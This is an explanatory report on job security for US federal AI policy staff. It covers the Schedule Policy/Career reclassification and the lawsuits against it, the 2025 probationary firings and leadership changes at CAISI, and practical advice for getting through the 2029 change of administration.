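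This argument is strongest for people who shape policy, but the list includes many others. Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* counted at least 529 legal positions, 288 in human resources and 342 in budget and finance. Some of these jobs influence policy, especially at OMB, where a budget examiner can affect which programs get money. The case is much weaker for a human resources manager. Bednar also found epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the list, and could not tell what policy work, if any, they did.

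The second argument is that agencies find it too hard to remove bad performers. The June order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and a quarter believed they could remove a seriously poor performer. Two-thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers.

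These figures measure managers' beliefs, which may be more pessimistic than the rules justify. But a manager who expects to fail probably won't try, so the belief itself is a problem. The surveys are a good reason to speed up the procedures, but they don't show why the fix should cover only jobs that influence policy or remove notice and reply altogether.

OPM's history of the civil service correctly says that the merit system began in 1883 without protection against most dismissals, and that most non-veterans had no outside appeal until the 1970s. But since 1912, the law had required written reasons for a dismissal and a chance to respond, partly to stop political pressure for removals. Schedule Policy/Career takes away those older safeguards as well as the newer appeals.

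The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a third argument, claiming that job protection hampers AI hiring. A manager might well hesitate to hire someone with unusual skills if a bad hire would be hard to undo. But agencies already have a probation period in which to correct one. The June order also mostly affects senior people already in their jobs, and hardly any of the listed titles mention AI. Pay and slow hiring look like bigger obstacles. Job security may even be one of the few advantages the government has with candidates who could earn more elsewhere.

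### The case against

Critics worry most about losing honest advice. An agency lawyer who can be fired without explanation has a reason to tell leaders what they want to hear, and so does an export control analyst who thinks a proposed chip rule will fail. The Partnership adds that lawyers may stop writing their advice down, which would leave Congress and the public with less of a record.

There is little direct evidence so far that this is happening. E&E News' *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order* reports interviews with 11 anonymous federal employees, who saw the reclassification as a way to put political pressure on managers. That is a small group, and they described their fears more than actual events. The Partnership also says research on at-will public employment, including in US states, finds no performance gain and a higher risk of political firings and staff turnover.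 That claim deserves some caution because the Partnership campaigns against the policy and doesn't name the studies in its analysis.

The administration has a serious reply to concerns about politicization. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* that the rule bans patronage, loyalty tests and political discrimination, and that agencies cannot use the schedule for mass layoffs. Kupor said that the Presidential Personnel Office, which handles political appointments, has no part in hiring or removing these employees.

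These promises are hard to enforce because the same agency that dismisses an employee also decides whether the dismissal broke the rules, and it doesn't have to let the employee see the evidence or respond. This would make it hard to prove that a firing was political, or for an honest agency to show that it wasn't. The Partnership found that the career SES had lost nearly 30 percent of its members since the end of 2024, and the schedule mainly covers jobs in the layer just below. OPM says the schedule excludes the SES. The Partnership found nine listed positions that resemble career SES jobs, but five had the generic title "senior advisor", and without the positions' grades, outsiders can't tell whether any of them are SES jobs.

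The due process objection starts from *Arnett v. Kennedy*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1974 that federal employees can have a constitutional interest in keeping their jobs. Bednar argues that the government therefore can't take away existing job protection without notice and a hearing. The argument is strongest for people who already had that protection when their job moved to Schedule Policy/Career. Someone who accepts a job already in the schedule never had that protection in it, so a ruling on this ground might not help them.

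### The lawsuits and the president's removal power

Three lawsuits from early 2025 challenge the schedule. The courts largely put them on hold until the president moved actual jobs:

- In *NTEU v. Trump*, in the federal district court in Washington, the National Treasury Employees Union challenges the executive order. In March 2026, the court agreed that the union could file an updated complaint within 14 days of an order moving jobs.
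- In *PEER v. Trump*, in Maryland, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and a group of unions challenge both the order and OPM's final rule.
- In *Government Accountability Project v. OPM*, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers is the lead plaintiff.

All three cases were still open in June 2026, when the unions said they would continue, and no court had decided whether the schedule was lawful. Bednar hopes the challengers' arguments will persuade lower courts to block the schedule, but he expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to them. Individual employees may have to wait longer before they can bring a challenge. Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer, told Defense One that a reclassified employee has suffered no legal harm until the agency takes action against them. Congress could settle the dispute by defining the disputed phrase or passing the Saving the Civil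 Service Act, which would limit the executive branch's power to reclassify jobs.

The administration also argues that, with or without the schedule, Article II of the Constitution lets the president remove some officials even if civil service laws protect them. In its final rule, OPM applies this argument to "inferior officers", meaning officials below the top ranks who hold significant authority of their own. OPM accepts that Congress has more power to protect ordinary employees.

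The Justice Department cited Article II when it dismissed Maurene Comey, a career federal prosecutor, in July 2025. Comey won a ruling on October 26, 2026. A December 1 ruling in the District of Columbia also concerned the president's constitutional removal power. Comey's case is not a test of Schedule Policy/Career, because she lost her job almost a year before the schedule covered anyone.

In Article II cases, courts decide whether the president can override job protections that Congress has granted, but not which jobs Congress meant to exclude from those protections. If the president ultimately wins the constitutional argument, far more career officials than the 8,000 could lose protection. Even if he loses, the people in Schedule Policy/Career will still be at will unless a court also rejects his reading of the statute.

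## Staying through a change of administration

A president's term ends at noon on January 20, and most political appointees leave by then. The outgoing White House usually asks them for resignation letters in the weeks before. The incoming team may keep a few for a while, mostly in national security. Appointees should expect to leave even if the new president is from the same party, because new presidents want to choose their own people.

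Career staff normally stay, and some gain authority for a time. The president can ask a senior career official to act in a Senate-confirmed post until a nominee takes office. For the first 120 days, a new agency head can't reassign career members of the SES against their will.

### What the research says about turnover

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. The presidency changed parties three times in those years. Appointees came and went with their party, but they found no such cycle among civil servants. About half of the civil servants were registered Democrats throughout, so at any given time a large share worked for a president from the other party.

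Staying did seem to affect people's work. The researchers compared the same procurement officers before and after a handover, and found that cost overruns were about 8 percent higher on contracts when the officer and the president were on opposite political sides. They think lower morale is the most likely cause. Most policy work lacks the measurable results of procurement, so the figure may not apply to someone drafting AI guidance.

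*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used records on millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. The paper found that more senior career employees left after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. It also found weaker evidence that executives one level down stayed longer, perhaps because they hoped to fill the vacancies. Staying is therefore usual for a mid-level analyst, but a division chief has more reason to expect colleagues to leave.

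Neither study covers 2025, when the administration put much more pressure on career staff to leave. It offered most of them pay through September 2025 if they resigned, and it planned large layoffs. A court paused thousands of those layoffs in May 2025. The Supreme Court later lifted the pause, but AFGE, which brought the case, says agencies never carried out most of the layoffs. The recent losses in the career SES include people who left under this pressure, so they aren't directly comparable with departures in the older research.

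### Why recent hires were exposed in 2025

Employees on probation were the easiest to dismiss because they had few appeal rights. On January 20, 2025, OPM told agencies to list all of them. It then directed agencies to fire everyone on the lists except the best performers in "mission critical" roles and people OPM had agreed to exempt. Agencies dismissed 25,406 probationary employees in less than a month, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

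An agency's wish to keep an employee was not enough. The National Transportation Safety Board decided to retain all 20 of its probationary employees, most of whom were working on recent disasters, but had to ask OPM for an exemption. OPM also supplied a form letter that gave performance as the reason for each dismissal, while telling agencies that an employee did not need a poor rating to be dismissed.

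AI staff looked especially vulnerable because so many were new. The Biden administration had hired 250 AI practitioners in a recruitment drive by October 2024, and the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare. Most staff at the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, were still on probation, and Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts could be fatal to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted" before the firings happened.

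NIST ultimately dismissed 73 probationary employees on March 3, about one in seven of the planned number. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidize chip manufacturing and that none were technical staff. The AI testers kept their jobs, but in February they could not have known they would.

In September 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that OPM had no authority to order the firings. He banned the form letter and told agencies to correct employees' records. The ruling came too late to be much of a safeguard. The Supreme Court had already paused an earlier order that reinstated employees at six agencies, and the remedies AFGE lists from the final ruling don't include reinstatement. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on August 28, 2026. It had not ruled as of AFGE's last update, in early October.

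An executive order from April 2025 has since made probation riskier. Previously, an employee who reached the end of probation stayed on unless the agency acted. Now the agency must certify in writing that keeping the person would serve the public interest, or the appointment ends. A new hire should ask their manager well before the deadline who will sign the certification.

Finishing probation may also protect people less than it used to. In 2026, OPM issued a rule on "suitability", the government's test of whether someone's character and conduct make them fit for federal work. AFGE says the rule lets OPM declare current employees unsuitable, order their removal and hear their appeals itself, in place of the MSPB. AFGE and three other unions sued over the rule in August, and also challenged one that requires managers to give each performance rating to a fixed share of employees. AFGE is a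 party to the case, and its summary doesn't cover how often OPM could use the removal power. But if the suitability rule survives, employees who have completed probation could lose access to an outside appeal even if they are never moved into Schedule Policy/Career.

### What happened at CAISI

CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly, but its main work has continued. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director and a former Biden White House adviser, left in February 2025, about two weeks after the inauguration. Her departure was ordinary for someone so closely tied to the previous president.

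In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but he also said the center would keep evaluating commercial AI systems.

The next upheaval came in April 2026, without a change of president. The department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post gave a different account, relayed by MeriTalk, that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked at Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over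 military use of its models.

Both accounts can be true, because the department gave no reason for reversing its decision. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of a past employer, even though the same administration had just chosen him.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over and resigned after three months. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director in July. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the department had expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

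The center has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. Some items on NIST's page for the center still use the older name.

| Director | Time in charge | Type of appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Not clear from public accounts |
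| Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | Not clear from public accounts |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Not clear from public accounts; Commerce called it temporary |
| Arvind Raman | Acting since July 2026 | Senate-confirmed as NIST director |

The legal category would have made little difference to Burns, because even a career employee has almost no protection in their first week.

It is also uncertain who really directs the center. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was coordination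 problems with Commerce. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross in November.

Critics of the arrangement worry that political officials could change or suppress test results. Defenders say that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The center has a budget of only $10 million a year, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety findings. Working from the White House gives career employees better access to decisions, but it may lead the next administration to see them as part of this one.

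Even appointees the president trusts often leave before he does. David Sacks left the White House in early 2026 for an outside advisory council, and another AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In October, Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

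The technical staff's jobs have been more stable than their directors', but not secure. The staff kept their jobs through the 2025 firings, and the center was still assessing new Chinese models in the summer of 2026. ABC News reports that people have since left, but doesn't say how many.

### Four people starting in January 2027

Suppose four people start work on Monday, January 4, 2027: a competitive service analyst, a GS-15 in Schedule Policy/Career who is new to government, a Schedule C adviser, and a university researcher on an IPA detail. The calendar is based on current rules.

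| Date | Analyst | GS-15 in Schedule Policy/Career | Schedule C adviser | IPA detailee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2027 | Starts probation | Starts at will | Starts at will | Starts two-year detail |
| December 2027 | Needs written certification to stay | No change | No change | No change |
| January 4, 2028 | Gains notice and appeal rights | Still at will | Still at will | Either employer can still end the detail |
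| November 7, 2028 (election) | No change | No change | Should be looking for the next job | Needs an extension to stay past January 3 |
| January 3, 2029 | No change | No change | Preparing to leave | Detail ends unless extended |
| January 20, 2029 (inauguration) | Stays | Stays, but the new leaders can dismiss them | Normally leaves by noon | At home, or on an extension the new leaders can end |

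The analyst has the most security at the handover, having had full appeal rights for a year. They would not get full career tenure, which normally gives more protection in a layoff, until January 2030.

The GS-15 does not gain job protection by serving longer in the schedule. A new president could abolish the schedule, as Biden did with Schedule F, or keep it and use it to remove people the previous administration hired. If the schedule were abolished, a GS-15 who had joined it from outside would have no earlier career status to return to, so they would need to know whether their service counted toward protection.

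The adviser could lose the job well before 2029, since Schedule C posts often depend on a particular boss. The detailee's first term ends 17 days before the inauguration, so outgoing officials would have to agree to an extension that their successors might not want. If the detailee started a few months later, the term would end after the handover, although the new leaders could still cut it short.

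People on loan at least have somewhere to return to. In June 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence fired six staff and sent 45 others back to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. Those 45 were on loan from other federal agencies, but an IPA detailee is in a similar position if their home employer has promised to take them back.

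### Preparing for a handover

The firings of 2025 are a strong reason to finish probation before the January 2029 inauguration. For a job with one year of probation, that means starting by about January 19, 2028. Because hiring can be slow, applying by the summer of 2027 would be sensible. Someone entering an excepted service job with a two-year wait for appeal rights would have to start by mid-January 2027.

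Employees should also check whether their position is in Schedule Policy/Career. Gilbert Employment Law's *How to Determine If You Are Now In Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) recommends comparing the position number and exact title on Standard Form 50, the government's record of a personnel action, with the list attached to the June 2026 order. The number and title are usually in box 10 or box 7, and the position description should have the number too. The firm notes that moving more positions into the schedule requires a separate presidential action, so employees should check again after each new order.

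It helps to work on something both parties want. CAISI's name and public message changed under Trump, but it still tests whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte has called for making it a permanent part of NIST. An employee may be able to choose a project that would be useful under any president over one that depends on a single executive order.

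Good records protect employees and their work. New leaders can more easily keep a testing method if a short note explains why the agency chose it, what alternatives it rejected and who approved the choice. Employees should keep their own copies of appointment forms and performance ratings, which would have helped anyone who received OPM's form letter. Work records belong on official systems. In September 2026, a judge sanctioned the government in a case over cuts at the Federal Emergency Management Agency because officials had deleted Signal messages about the cuts.

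Savings matter because dismissal can be fast. During the 2025 firings, OPM told agencies to dismiss people immediately but allowed up to four weeks of paid leave. Schedule C appointees don't qualify for severance pay, and career employees generally qualify only after a year of service. Having several months of living expenses saved would make it easier for any of the four people in the calendar to refuse a bad instruction.

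Before they are tired or under pressure, people should decide what would make them resign. A scientist at CAISI might decide to stay if leaders refused to publish a test result, but to leave if they ordered it changed. People should also plan what to try before resigning, such as raising the issue with an inspector general or moving to another office. Employees who resign usually give up the right to appeal and any severance pay, so they should speak to an employment lawyer before signing anything.

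### Whether to stay

In February 2025, a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy asked 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* whether to leave. The employee was not in a leadership role and had doubted their effectiveness even before the new administration arrived. They were considering moving to the private sector, a nonprofit or the Agriculture Department.

The adviser thought staying could be worth it because US policy might be the most important way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in the near future, and the government had few people who understood the technology well. Even someone outside leadership could contribute a lot. The adviser was less keen on Agriculture, which would waste the employee's experience and might be no more stable.

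The point about scarce expertise is still persuasive, especially for an office as small as CAISI. The adviser also expected "some gradual stabilisation in the government", but the mass firings at NIST came within weeks, and Schedule Policy/Career followed in 2026. Someone deciding now should assume the disruption could continue until the handover, and perhaps after it.

The best reason to leave is that the job no longer gives a person any influence. Expertise does little good if leaders ignore it, and the procurement study suggests that people who disagree with their leaders may do worse work. 80,000 Hours also warned about burnout and said nobody should make themselves miserable in an unsustainable job. It pointed to openings at the RAND Corporation, the Brookings Institution and the Secure AI Project, but noted that many other federal employees might be competing for them.

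For three years after leaving, former competitive service employees can usually return to a career job without competing against the general public, and those with full career tenure can do so indefinitely. They still need an agency that wants to hire them. An analyst who has become ineffective could spend a few years at a think tank and come back under a different president, possibly at a higher grade.

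### Moving from a political appointment to a career job

Some appointees try to stay past the handover by moving into career jobs, which critics call "burrowing in". This is legal if the person wins the job on merit. Since 2010, OPM has required agencies to get its approval before giving a career job to anyone who has held a political appointment in the past five years. OPM checks that the competition was open and fair and that the agency didn't create the job for that person.

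The Schedule C adviser in the calendar would need this approval until January 2034 if they left on inauguration day. To be sure of finishing probation before the handover, they would have to start a career job by about January 19, 2028. Moving in the last months of the administration would be the worst option, because the former appointee would still be easy to dismiss when new leaders arrived.

Career employees who are considering a political post should check their return rights first. A career SES member who accepts a presidential appointment can generally go back to the SES, unless they left the appointment for misconduct, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A GS-14 who takes a Schedule C job has no similar right to their old post. They can usually still apply for career jobs as a former employee, but they would need OPM's approval like any other appointee.
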